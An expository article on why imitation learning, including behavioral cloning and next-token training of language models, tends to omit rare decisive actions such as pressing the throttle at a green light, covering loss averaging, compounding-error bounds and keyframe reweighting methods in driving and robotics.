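# Why imitation learning misses rare decisive actions

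## What imitation learning copies, and what makes an action decisive

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from recordings of someone doing it. The machine gets examples of what an expert observed and then did, and training adjusts it until it acts much as the expert did. Nobody has to write rules for the task or a formula that scores success. Engineers use the method for self-driving cars, robot arms and game-playing programs, and the basic training of language models is a form of it. It often works well, but a recurring failure is that the trained system matches nearly every recorded step and leaves out the one the task depends on.

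*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a car waiting at a red light, drawn from driving simulator recordings. Suppose the recording runs at ten frames a second and the wait lasts thirty seconds. For 300 frames, the driver's action is to stay put. At frame 301 the light turns green, and the driver presses the throttle and keeps pressing it for about the next hundred frames.

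Checked against the recording, a system that ignores the camera and repeats the last action would make only one error in about 400 frames. It correctly predicts "stay" throughout the wait, then wrongly predicts "stay" again at frame 301, when the driver presses the throttle. From frame 302 on, the last recorded action is the driver's throttle, so it predicts "throttle" and is right. On a real road, no driver presses the throttle at frame 301. The system keeps repeating its own last action, which was "stay", so the car never moves.

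### The loss is an average over steps

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and the actions the expert took. A policy is the trained system's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. A copycat policy predicts the next action from previous actions and ignores the scene. The simplest way to get a policy from demonstrations is behavioral cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning. Training shows the policy each recorded observation, compares its action with the expert's, and adjusts the policy to shrink the difference.

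The loss is the number that training shrinks. For actions that are quantities, such as a steering angle or a throttle position, the usual choice is the squared error, averaged over all N recorded steps:

L = (1/N) Σₜ (π(oₜ) − aₜ)²

Here oₜ is the observation at step t (often with the last few observations attached), aₜ is the expert's action and π(oₜ) is the policy's action. If we code "stay" as 0 and "throttle" as 1, the copycat policy has an error of 1 on one frame and 0 on the other 399, so its average loss is 0.0025.

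Where the policy outputs probabilities over possible actions, the loss is the average negative log-likelihood, the form that *LM-GRASP* (2026) gives for a system that learns to build schedules one job at a time:

L = −(1/N) Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

A frame adds about 0.01 to the sum if the policy gave the expert's action a probability of 99%, and about 4.6 if it gave that action 1%. The squared error adds at most 1 for the missed throttle, so this version penalizes confident misses much more heavily. But both divide by N, and both give a frame of waiting the same weight as the frame where the light changes.

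Neither formula measures whether the car made progress. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes a setting where the demonstrations contain observations and actions but no rewards, while the goal is a policy that earns nearly as much reward as the expert when it acts on its own. Training fits the policy to the expert's actions in the hope that it will also earn that reward.

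### Predicting the next word is the same kind of copying

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Foster and colleagues show that the standard training objective for such models is behavioral cloning with the log-likelihood loss. The situation is the prompt plus every token written so far. The action is the next token, and adding it to the text makes the next situation. The expert is whoever wrote the training text. Text is simpler than the road in one respect, since it changes only when the writer adds to it.

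According to *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), imitation by next-token prediction dominates both the pretraining of language models on huge amounts of general text and their supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples of good answers. This training uses teacher forcing, which means the model always gets the correct earlier tokens as context, much as the copycat policy always got the driver's real previous action.

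*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early paper on training assistants, describes its imitation learning as this loss applied to the better of two responses. The model improved significantly when the researchers left the prompt out of the loss and counted only the response tokens, which shows that the choice of steps to average over can affect how well the model performs.

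### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The copycat policy passed an open-loop test and failed a closed-loop one. An open-loop test scores the policy's predictions against a recording, so the next frame is always the one the expert's actions produced, whatever the policy predicts. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions affect what happens next, and the policy has to deal with the result. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes open-loop scores as coming from situations the expert got into, and closed-loop scores as coming from situations the policy gets itself into.

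People keep using open-loop tests because they are inexpensive, repeatable and need no simulator. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), these tests cannot measure how errors accumulate, how other road users react or whether the policy can recover. They are also too strict in places. Guan and colleagues point out that a policy is marked down for taking a bend slightly wider than the driver did, even if its path is just as safe or safer. The same score can therefore penalize a harmless difference in a hundred frames, but count only one frame of error for a mistake that would leave the car stuck at a junction.

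A robot can likewise carry out a sequence of actions that looks good without finishing the task. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing the cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. Whatever the cause, the robot begins its next action without a secure hold on the cup.

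A closed-loop test does not always catch a missing action. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) examined Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop driving benchmark with 220 simulated routes. Its comfort score splits each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if acceleration, turning and jerk stay within limits. A car that stays stopped, like the copycat at the green light, therefore passes in every segment. Across eight driving models, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent standing still. The two models with the highest comfort scores stood still for 46% and 48% of the time and had the two lowest driving scores.

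A second problem with the same benchmark was that its default controller could replace a model's steering with an angle toward the next point on the route. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this off on a ten-route subset, one model's driving score fell from 53 to 20, while another's hardly changed. Under the default settings, a baseline that ignored its sensors, held a constant speed and steered only toward the route point scored 49. So a closed-loop test provides evidence about a missing action only when the policy itself is in control and the score depends on completing the task.

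### What makes an action decisive

An action is decisive if omitting it or getting it wrong changes whether the task succeeds. The many other steps are filler, where small deviations hardly affect the outcome. This definition depends only on an action's consequences, not on how often it occurs or how it looks in the data.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) give the most careful formal version in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* They write Q*(s, a) for the total reward expected after taking action a in situation s and then acting perfectly. A situation is non-critical if a large set of actions have Q* values within ε/H of the best action's, and critical if only a few do, where ε is a small allowance and H is the length of the task. Dividing by H means that someone who chose actions within this margin at every step would lose at most about ε in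 total.

In one of their examples, a robot hand still far from an object can approach it along many paths and reverse most mistakes, but few motions work at the moment of the grasp. In another, a person crossing a wide hall can wander but has to be precise at the doorway. Some tasks have no such room for error, such as following a path along a cliff edge, where every step is critical.

Oddly, the Q* measure does not count frame 301 at the red light as critical. It assumes a perfect driver takes over straight after the mistake, so missing the green light by one frame loses only a tenth of a second. But the copycat policy stays in control, and its mistake at frame 301 guarantees the same mistake at frame 302 and at every frame after that. A single press of the throttle from outside would have set the car going. The action is decisive given how this policy will carry on. That seems a more useful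 way to measure decisiveness when studying imitation failures, since the learner has to keep driving after its own mistake.

Whether an action is decisive also depends on which errors it is compared with. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) defines a critical situation as one where acting at random would be much worse than acting well. In the video game Pong, a paddle with plenty of time to reach the ball is not in one. But random actions include unlikely errors, which can make an ordinary situation count as critical. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car on a straight, empty road, where a sudden swerve would put it into a wall, and suggests giving more weight to plausible actions. By the same reasoning, the 300 frames of waiting at the red light are filler because the errors a cloned policy is likely to make there,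 such as pressing the brake slightly more or less, change nothing. Driving off against the red would be a disaster, so each frame would matter if that error were given equal weight.

Success also has to be defined. According to *Reject Only Critical Tokens* (2025), whether a token is pivotal depends on the prompt, the text so far, the model that will continue it and the measure of success. For example, if the only goal at the junction were to avoid a collision, the car that never moves would succeed completely.

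Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CARL*, measured this unevenness in a language-model agent that answers questions by searching the web. At each of 294 points in the agent's work, they sampled alternative actions, had the agent finish from there by always taking its most likely option, and recorded how much the final reward varied. The choice made almost no difference at more than half of the points and a large difference at around a tenth. Because the agent itself continues after each action, this measure fits the green-light case better than Q* does.

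### Rare, hard to predict, and unusual are different things

The throttle press at the green light is rare in the recording, but rarity doesn't make an action decisive, and plenty of rare actions don't matter. A driver may adjust the mirror once in an hour, and a policy that never learns to do it will still arrive. Text also has many such cases. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the unlikely tokens in a model's reasoning include "wait", which can change the direction of an argument, along with words like "also" and "that", which mostly have no effect.

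The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a language model from Microsoft, describes a model solving a mathematics problem that it initially had a 31% chance of getting right. After every token, the researchers ran 529 new completions and counted the correct ones. The word "negative" changed the likely outcome from failure to success. The model had given that word a probability of 0.31, and many far less likely words in the same solution had little effect.

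Being hard to predict is closer to being decisive, but the two are still different. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for single tokens after which a model's chance of a correct answer falls sharply. In one solution, a model factorizing 1,092 wrote a second 7 where a 3 belonged, and most continuations from there went wrong. For one model, on incorrect solutions to grade-school problems, restarting just before such a token gave a correct answer on 60% of single tries, compared with 23% when the token was kept. Depending on the model, between 9% and 48% of these tokens were produced with near certainty, so the model's confidence did not show that they were decisive.

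Shen and colleagues found that their agent was on average less certain at the points that mattered, but uncertainty is at best a clue that an action is decisive. It also depends on what information the prediction uses. The driver's throttle press is impossible to predict from the previous 300 actions but easy to predict from a picture of the traffic light.

Rare decisive actions are also different from rare situations. Driving researchers call scenes that a car very seldom meets the long tail, and they build special tests for them. But a decisive moment can also occur in a common scene, such as a traffic light turning green. That moment is rare in the data because it is brief, so collecting more unusual scenes would not obviously help. An unusual or dangerous scene also need not contain a decisive action. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) observes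 that once a collision is imminent, all the available actions may lead to much the same result. The decisive action came earlier, perhaps when the road still looked normal.

### Four views of the cause

There are four possible explanations for why a policy that copies so much leaves out the throttle press. The loss may give the decisive step too little weight, in which case training should weight it more heavily. The learner may have seen only the situations the driver got into, and need an expert's corrections in the ones it gets into itself. It may have learned the pattern of the driver's actions without the reason for them, in which case it needs to be given the reason. Or the method may be sound, and the learner may just need more data and capacity to get the rare action right.

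## How a small average error can hide a missing action

Under ideal conditions, a cloned policy would not leave out the throttle press. Suppose there are unlimited demonstrations, the policy can represent any rule, and its observations contain everything the driver acted on. Minimizing the log-likelihood loss (log loss for short) then reproduces the driver exactly, rare actions included. This follows from a standard identity. If π*(a | o) is the demonstrator's probability of taking action a after observation o, and π(a | o) is the policy's, the expected loss has two parts:

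E[−log π(a | o)] = H(π*) + KL(π* ‖ π)

The first part, the entropy H(π*), measures how unpredictable the demonstrator is, and training cannot change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π*(a | o) / π(a | o)) over the demonstrator's actions. It reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy's probabilities equal the demonstrator's, so only an exact copy of the demonstrator achieves the lowest possible loss.

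A policy therefore misses an action only when something limits what it can learn. There may be too few demonstrations, the network may be too small, the training may be too short, or the camera may not show what the driver reacted to. Some error is then unavoidable, and training pushes it toward the steps where it adds least to the average loss, regardless of how it affects the task.

### Equal scores, different outcomes

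In a 500-step task with 5 decisive steps, a policy that copies the other 495 steps correctly but gets those 5 wrong is 99% accurate and always fails. A second policy gets the decisive steps right but makes recoverable mistakes on 25 of the others. It can complete the task, but because it is only 95% accurate, choosing by accuracy would select the first policy.

A policy with an independent 1% chance of error at every step also averages 99% accuracy, but it gets all five decisive steps right in about 95% of runs (0.99⁵). If errors on filler steps are harmless, the same accuracy is therefore compatible with a success rate of 0% or 95%. Always missing one step in 500 lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, so accuracy alone can rule out a consistently missed step only when it is above 99.8%.

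### A hundredfold error that costs almost nothing

Since log loss penalizes confident misses heavily, it might seem to protect rare actions. But the penalty applies only as often as the action occurs. Suppose the demonstrator takes an action with probability 0.001 and the policy gives it a hundredth of that, 0.00001. The divergence is

0.001 × log(0.001 / 0.00001) + 0.999 × log(0.999 / 0.99999) ≈ 0.0036 nats,

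where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. For comparison, suppose a demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A policy that goes left about 54% of the time has the same divergence, and nobody would notice. The rare action, though, has almost disappeared. Over 1,000 such steps, the demonstrator takes it at least once in 63% of runs and the policy in 1%.

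Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study this problem in language models in *The Coverage Principle*. Because the divergence is the mean of a log ratio, it can hide what happens in the tail, so they measure the tail directly. Their measure is the share of the demonstrator's responses to which the model gives a probability at least N times lower than the demonstrator does. They prove that this share is at most KL / (log N − 1). For N = 100 and a divergence of 0.0036, the limit is 0.1%, which is almost exactly the rare action's share in the example. A divergence this small is therefore just large enough to allow an action of that frequency to almost disappear from the model's behavior.

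Chen and colleagues also found this effect during training on a graph reasoning task, where the divergence kept improving while the tail measure sometimes got worse. When the model had many attempts at each problem, the tail measure better predicted whether one of them would be correct.

Limited data can omit the action altogether. In 1,000 recorded steps, an action with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of never occurring. A policy that matches the recorded frequencies then gives it probability zero. This makes the true divergence infinite, but the loss on those recordings does not reflect this because no recorded step contains the action. Chen and colleagues call such cases missing mass. In their analysis, the damage to average performance is limited because the missing responses are a small share of all responses. However, the policy can still fail at a task that depends on one of them.

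### Sampling compared with taking the likeliest action

A policy can also learn the right probability for an action and still never take it. Suppose a demonstrator watches an unchanging screen and presses a button once, on a frame chosen uniformly at random from 40. The policy sees the same screen on every frame and cannot tell how long it has waited. Each recording ends with the press and lasts 20.5 frames on average, so the demonstrator presses on 1 frame in 20.5. The policy therefore minimizes log loss by giving "press" a probability of about 0.049 on every frame.

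What happens next depends on how that output becomes an action:

- If the policy always takes the likeliest action, it never presses, because waiting has a probability of 0.951 on every frame.
- If training used squared error, with "wait" as 0 and "press" as 1, the policy outputs the average, 0.049. That is a twentieth of a press, on every frame, and an ordinary button would not respond.
- If the policy samples, choosing "press" at random on 4.9% of frames, it presses after 20.5 frames on average, the same as the demonstrator.

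Frame-by-frame accuracy is a bad way to rank these policies. The policy that never presses agrees with the recordings on 95.1% of frames, while the sampling policy agrees on only 90.7% because it often presses at a different time from the demonstrator.

However, the sampling policy waits more than 40 frames in 13.5% of runs, which the demonstrator never does. It also cannot time the press to an event. A car that sampled its throttle this way at ten frames a second would pull away after about two seconds on average, whatever the color of the light. Giving the policy better information helps more than sampling. With a clock as input, the correct probability of pressing rises from 1/40 on the first frame to 1 on frame 40, so even a policy that always takes the most likely action would press by then. If the policy could see what made the demonstrator press, it could also get the timing right.

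Modern robot policies usually do sample their actions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard approach as training a generative model of the demonstrator's actions and sampling from it. But the paper notes that diffusion policies, a common type, rarely produce clearly separate alternatives, and it found little sign of such alternatives in its own policies. If a trained policy produces only one kind of action, its samples are small variations on that action, and a rare alternative such as closing the gripper may never come up.

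### How much an imitator may leave out

Total variation distance makes the room for omission precise. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

If an imitator Q is within distance e of the demonstrator P, then Q(A) is at least P(A) − e for any event A. The imitator may therefore give probability zero to any event whose probability under P is e or less. The distance alone can't guarantee more than this, because an imitator that copies everything except A, and does something else in its place, is at a distance of exactly P(A) from the demonstrator.

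Whether a small average error can hide a missing action depends on whether the error is measured over single frames or complete runs. The driver at the red light starts off from rest in one frame out of 400, so the probability of that event in a randomly picked frame is 0.0025. A policy that never starts off can therefore still be within 0.0025 of the driver on single frames. But the driver starts off in every run, so a policy within 0.05 of the driver over complete runs would have to start off in at least 95% of them.

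A policy could therefore be close to the driver on the average frame and still leave the car stuck, but not if it were close over complete runs. Even a policy within 0.01 of the driver over complete runs may never brake for a child if the driver has to do so in one run out of a hundred.

### Counting errors by the value they lose

These distances measure how much behavior differs, without regard to what the difference costs. The performance difference lemma gives the cost exactly. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, credit it to work by Howard in 1960 and by Kakade and Langford in 2002. Let J(π) be the total reward a policy expects to earn. Let Q*ₕ(x, a) be the reward still to come if action a is taken in situation x at step h and the demonstrator does everything after that. (Here the star refers to the demonstrator, who may not be perfect.) Then

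J(π*) − J(π) = Σₕ E_{x ∼ dₕ} [ Σₐ (π*ₕ(a | x) − πₕ(a | x)) Q*ₕ(x, a) ]

where dₕ is the distribution of situations that the learner itself reaches at step h. In words, the learner's total shortfall is the sum, over every step, of the value lost by taking the learner's action instead of the demonstrator's, in the situations the learner gets into.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) give a short proof in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They consider a run in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the demonstrator finishes the task. The demonstrator takes every step when t = 0, and the learner takes every step when t reaches the final step. Raising t by one gives the learner one more step, and the change in expected reward is the value lost at that step. These changes add up to the whole gap in expected reward between the demonstrator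 and the learner.

Behavioral cloning weights each error by how often the situation occurs in the demonstrations, while the lemma weights it by the value lost and by how often the learner reaches that situation. Suppose that in the 500-step task a success scores one point and a failure scores zero, and that nobody can repair a missed decisive step. The first missed decisive step then adds a full point to the shortfall, while the 25 recoverable filler errors add nothing.

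The lemma also explains the car at the green light, where a single missed frame seemed to delay the car by only a tenth of a second. If the car earns one point for each of the last hundred frames in which it drives, the driver earns 100 points and the copycat policy earns none. At each of those frames, staying put loses exactly one point compared with pressing the throttle and letting the driver continue. The copycat stays at the green light for all hundred frames and loses 100 points, but the cloning loss counts the error only once because the driver stood there for only one frame.

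The lemma cannot simply replace the cloning loss, because ordinary demonstrations contain no rewards for computing Q* and don't show which situations the learner will reach.

### Do errors compound?

A separate body of theory addresses the difference between the situations the demonstrator encounters and those the learner encounters. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that errors can compound, making the loss in performance grow with the square of the task's length. If a policy makes a mistake with probability ε in the demonstrator's situations, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, the extra cost over T steps is at most T²ε.

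Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain where the square comes from in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. If the learner errs with probability ε at each step, the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it never recovers, it loses all T − t + 1 steps from t onward. Weighting each loss by its probability and summing over t gives an expected loss of at most T²ε. For a 500-step task and an error rate of one in 10,000, this bound is 25 steps. At an error rate of 1%, the bound is 2,500 steps, which is more than the whole task, so it provides no useful guarantee.

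The same thing can happen when a model predicts a sequence from its own earlier outputs. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen. A model that errs 0.1% of the time when given the correct previous output would average half a mistake in 500 steps. If it were given its own previous output instead, it would average about 92 mistakes, according to Kääriäinen's formula.

Mistakes do less harm when they are easy to repair. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most uTε if the demonstrator could recover from any one wrong action at an added cost of u or less. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, which is why their algorithm, DAgger, collects expert actions there. The stuck car can make its first error without any compounding, though, because at frame 301 it is in exactly the situation the driver was in.

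Later work found that the quadratic bound made cloning look worse than it is. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning solves Ross and Bagnell's example perfectly from a single demonstration. The example shows how badly a policy with a given error rate could do, but cloning would not produce that policy. Still, they prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the learner can ask the expert what to do. Their proof relies on situations missing from the data, where the learner can only guess.

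Foster and colleagues then showed in 2024 that the dependence on length can disappear under log loss. Minimizing log loss over all the steps is the same as finding the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most likely. It therefore controls closeness over complete runs, the kind that would rule out the stuck car. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove, with probability at least 1 − δ,

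J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies training can choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. With a million candidate policies, a reward of 1 for success and 99% confidence, about 3,100 demonstrations keep the success rate within five percentage points of the demonstrator's. The number is the same for a task of 50 steps or 5,000.

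Errors don't multiply in this analysis because it counts runs with any disagreement. The learner and the demonstrator are in the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is acting. The result is also consistent with the quadratic lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, whose setting allows a separate rule for every step. The number of candidate policies then grows so fast with the task's length that the result depends on length again through log |Π|. A network that uses the same parameters at every step avoids this dependence.

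In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, Foster and colleagues found no significant increase in the gap between the expert's and the imitator's performance as the tasks got longer. The gap did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert, which had to be more complex to handle longer strings.

If the bound's conditions hold and there are enough demonstrations, a policy cannot skip an action in most of its runs when success always depends on that action, as it does on the throttle press. If a trained car never pulls away, then a condition did not hold, there were too few demonstrations, or training did not reach the minimum of the loss. The bound depends on the number of demonstrations, not the number of frames, so a longer recording of the same wait does not improve it.

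### Where the guarantee weakens

The guarantee is weaker when a demonstrator acts differently in the same situation. Foster and colleagues prove that the gap then generally shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations. Halving it can take four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a consistent demonstrator. Access to the demonstrator during training does not remove this worst case.

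A more serious problem arises when no available policy matches the demonstrator. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that training with log loss can then produce a policy whose error grows with the length of the task, even though a much better policy was available. One cause they mention is that the demonstrator uses the whole history while the policy sees only the present, as with the button. They prove that any training objective that adds up separate losses for each step has this problem in the worst case, even if some steps are given heavier weights in advance. Other methods can avoid the growth in principle, but they also show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can come close to doing so in a simplified class of language models.

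There is good evidence that human demonstrators use more than the current observation. Lazzati and colleagues trained policies on 90 simulated robot tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each. The person's action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier. If people had been reacting only to the current observation, that observation should have predicted their actions at least as well as an older one. Policies that acted on delayed observations did as well as those using action chunking, the common practice of predicting several actions and carrying them out in sequence.

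Asking the expert can help here, for a different reason from the one in the original theory. Viano and colleagues prove that when a learner can query the expert in the situations the learner reaches, it is enough for the learner to represent how much each action is worth to the expert, rather than the expert's actions themselves. Without such queries, this is not enough in general. In their simulations, querying had the largest advantage over cloning when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

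Continuous actions weaken the guarantee in another way. A policy can match a button press exactly, but it will hardly ever match a steering angle to the last decimal. Total variation treats any mismatch as complete, so an error of a thousandth of a degree counts as much as an error of ninety degrees. The policy then can't achieve the distances that Foster and colleagues rely on.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner's error when it acts can become exponentially larger than its error on the demonstrations as the task gets longer. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and consistent and disturbances to the system die out on their own. In their construction, the demonstrations fit two possible systems, so the learner cannot tell which one it is in, and the corrections that keep one stable make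 the other unstable.

The result applies to simple policies, and several methods avoid it. Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion policies accumulated less error than ordinary regression on such a system, and that action chunking reduced it further. They also prove that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are varied enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also supports chunking and more varied data. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) divides continuous actions into discrete steps while limiting the rounding error.

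## The view that training should give decisive steps more weight

If the ordinary loss gives the decisive step too little weight, the natural remedy is loss reweighting, which makes errors on chosen steps count for more. Training can either multiply the loss on those steps or sample them more often. The demonstrations and the network can stay the same, so this is probably the easiest of the four remedies to try.

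### When the copycat has the lower loss

Wen and colleagues started from a problem that driving researchers had reported for more than fifteen years. A policy that gets the last few camera images sometimes drives worse than one that gets only the current image, even though it predicts the driver's recorded actions more accurately. The extra images should help, because a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. But they also let the policy work out what the driver had just been doing, and the driver's next action is usually the same.

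Their explanation rests on an inequality. A changepoint is a step at which the demonstrator's action cannot be predicted from the actions just before it. Suppose the copycat policy has a squared error of 1 at every changepoint and 0 everywhere else. Its average loss is then simply c, the share of changepoints in the data. Let π_best be the policy that would drive best, out of all those the network could represent. Training prefers the copycat to this policy whenever

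MSE(π_best) > c

where MSE is the mean squared error on the demonstrations. At the red light, c is 1/400, or 0.0025. A policy that pulls away correctly at the green light but is off by 0.06 on every frame has a loss of 0.0036. That could be a car that holds the throttle at 94% where the driver held it at 100%. By the ordinary loss, it is worse than a car that never moves.

Long steady stretches lower c, which makes the inequality more likely to hold. Noisy demonstrations and complicated images do the same by raising the error of even the best policy. Wen and colleagues say the argument is not fully rigorous, because some other policy might both drive well and have a lower loss than the copycat. Under ideal conditions, an exact copy of the driver would be such a policy, so the inequality matters only when training can't find one.

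If training gives frame 301 five times the weight, the copycat's weighted average loss rises from 1/400 to 5/404, or about 0.012. A good policy can then be off by as much as 0.11 on every frame and still have a lower loss.

### Finding the changepoints automatically

Wen and colleagues identify changepoints automatically. They first train a small two-layer network to predict the driver's action from previous actions alone, without images, which makes it a copycat by construction. They then run it over the recordings and use its squared error at each step as a changepoint score. The score stays close to zero while the car waits, then jumps when the driver presses the throttle.

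Next, they turn the scores into weights. In the driving experiments, the tenth of frames with the highest scores got a weight of 5 and all the others a weight of 1, so the top tenth carried 36% of the total weight. Finally, they train the real policy, which does get images, on the weighted loss:

L = Σₜ wₜ (π(oₜ) − aₜ)²

For driving, they used absolute error instead of squared error. Computing the weights took less than 15 minutes on their largest dataset, and the trained policy runs exactly like an ordinary one.

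Although the method trains only on recordings, they chose the weight of 5 and the 10% cutoff by checking how well the resulting policies performed in closed-loop tests in the simulator. Weights of 4, 5 and 6 all gave success rates between 41% and 44%, so the exact weight did not matter much.

### Results in a driving simulator

The main experiments used CARLA, a city-driving simulator, with 100 hours of recordings from a rule-based expert that could read the simulator's internal state. Wen and colleagues trained three policies per method and tested each policy three times on 100 routes in dense traffic. The policy received the car's speed as an input in one setting but not in the other.

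| Training method | Routes completed, speed given | Routes completed, no speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning from a single image | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Cloning from several recent images | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Several images, changepoints weighted | 43.4% | 36.8% |
| Several images, DAgger with 120,000 expert queries | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Several images, last action removed from the network's features | 35.7% | 27.4% |
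| Several images, older ones hidden at random | 34.0% | 25.3% |
| Several images, weights from a general changepoint detector | 28.7% | 20.0% |
| Several images, weights by action frequency | 20.3% | 14.7% |
| Several images, boosting | 3.0% | 10.0% |

When the policy was given its speed, weighting the changepoints raised success by ten percentage points, but only to the level of a policy that saw a single image. Speed was probably the main information the older images added, so leaving them out worked equally well. The setting without speed is better evidence for weighting. A single image is not enough to drive by in that setting, and weighting raised success from 25.7% to 36.8% while keeping the history the policy needed.

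When the policy was given the speed, the errors also changed as the view predicts. Weighting reduced the error at changepoints by 22% on held-out recordings and increased it by 27% on the other frames. The average error over all frames rose by about 10%, yet the car completed more routes. Without the speed, the weighted policy had lower error than the unweighted one both at changepoints and elsewhere, even on the training data and even by the unweighted loss, which only the unweighted policy was trained to minimize. Wen and colleagues suggest that the weights kept training from settling on a shortcut.

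DAgger, which learns from expert corrections, drove faster than the weighted policy (18.5 km/h against 14.9) but had more collisions (60 against 43). This comparison doesn't clearly show that weighting is better than correction. The recordings already included deliberately disturbed driving, which gives a policy some of the practice that corrections provide. In tests on simulated robots, DAgger with 1,000 queries scored higher than weighting on the hopping robot, about the same on the running robot and lower on the walking robot.

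The benefit of weighting evidently depends on which frames get the weight, since some other weighting methods did worse than no weighting. The action-frequency method sorted the driver's actions into six groups and gave more weight to the smaller groups, but a rare action isn't necessarily decisive. Boosting repeatedly raised the weight of the frames the current policy got wrong, and a car driven by the resulting policy averaged 1.9 km/h. Some of those frames may be unpredictable for any policy.

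Wen and colleagues also built a toy version of the green-light problem, with one car, a straight road and a traffic light. The ordinary policy that took several images as input sometimes stopped at seemingly random places and would not start again. Weighting eliminated these failures, but overall success rose only from 95.1% to 97.8% because the task was so easy.

### Keeping the informative frames of a robot demonstration

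In *FrameSkip*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on a pretrained model of images and text. They change which frames are sampled during training and keep the loss the same. They found that their robots usually handled the approach to an object and the return, but failed more often in the short stages of alignment, grasping and release.

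Their method scores every frame of a demonstration by three cues:

- The change in action counts for 60% of the score. It measures how far the action differs from the previous one, plus a small term for how much the next three actions vary.
- The visual change relative to the change in action counts for 20%. It is large when the scene changes a lot while the robot's command hardly does, for example when an object starts to move on contact.
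- The position in the task counts for 20%. It is high where critical stages tend to fall, which Yu and colleagues estimated by marking those stages in 5% of the recordings.

The score goes up further if the gripper opens or closes at that frame. Training starts on all the frames, then uses five batches from the top-scoring 20% for every batch from the full recordings. In this second stage, a top-scoring frame comes up on average about 26 times as often as any other frame, a much larger difference than the fivefold weight in the driving experiments.

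Yu and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on three simulated benchmarks, using the same network and the same number of training steps. The average success rate was 76.15%, up from 66.50% with ordinary training. It rose from 47.8% to 59.5% on tabletop tasks for a two-handed robot, from 55.2% to 71.6% on four tasks for a single arm, and from 96.5% to 97.4% on a benchmark that ordinary training had nearly solved. Nearly two thirds of the gain on the four tasks came from one of them, putting an eggplant in a basket.

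A control experiment kept a random 20% of frames instead. Its average success rate was 66.83%, almost the same as with all the frames, so the gain did not come from training on fewer frames. Choosing frames by the change in action alone gave 69.53%, using all three cues gave 74.51%, and also protecting the gripper changes raised it to 76.15%.

On the two-handed robot, success was 59.5% when the method kept 20% of the frames, 56.75% at 40%, 59.75% at 50% and 55.92% at 60%. These differences of a few points look like noise, but the gap to ordinary training, which succeeded 47.8% of the time, is much larger.

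All these success rates come from simulators, although one of the three benchmarks used recordings of a real robot for training. Robot arms are also a favorable case for the method, because changes in the gripper command mark many of their decisive moments in the data.

### Keyframes from people, from rules and as waypoints

A person can also mark the important moments directly. Akgun and colleagues studied this in 2012 with robots that people taught by moving the arm. The teacher recorded a series of poses, called keyframes, and the robot filled in the motion between them. Teachers know why a pose matters, which can't be determined by a rule from the actions alone, but they have to mark every demonstration.

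*FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what such labeling involves at a large scale. Annotators divided 40,543 recordings of a two-armed robot, 1,718 hours in all, into 533,913 subtasks such as picking up a plate. A separate team then checked a sample of the labels. Subtask boundaries locate a grasp less precisely than a keyframe would, because the median subtask lasts 8.6 seconds, or about 260 video frames, and the grasp happens somewhere within it.

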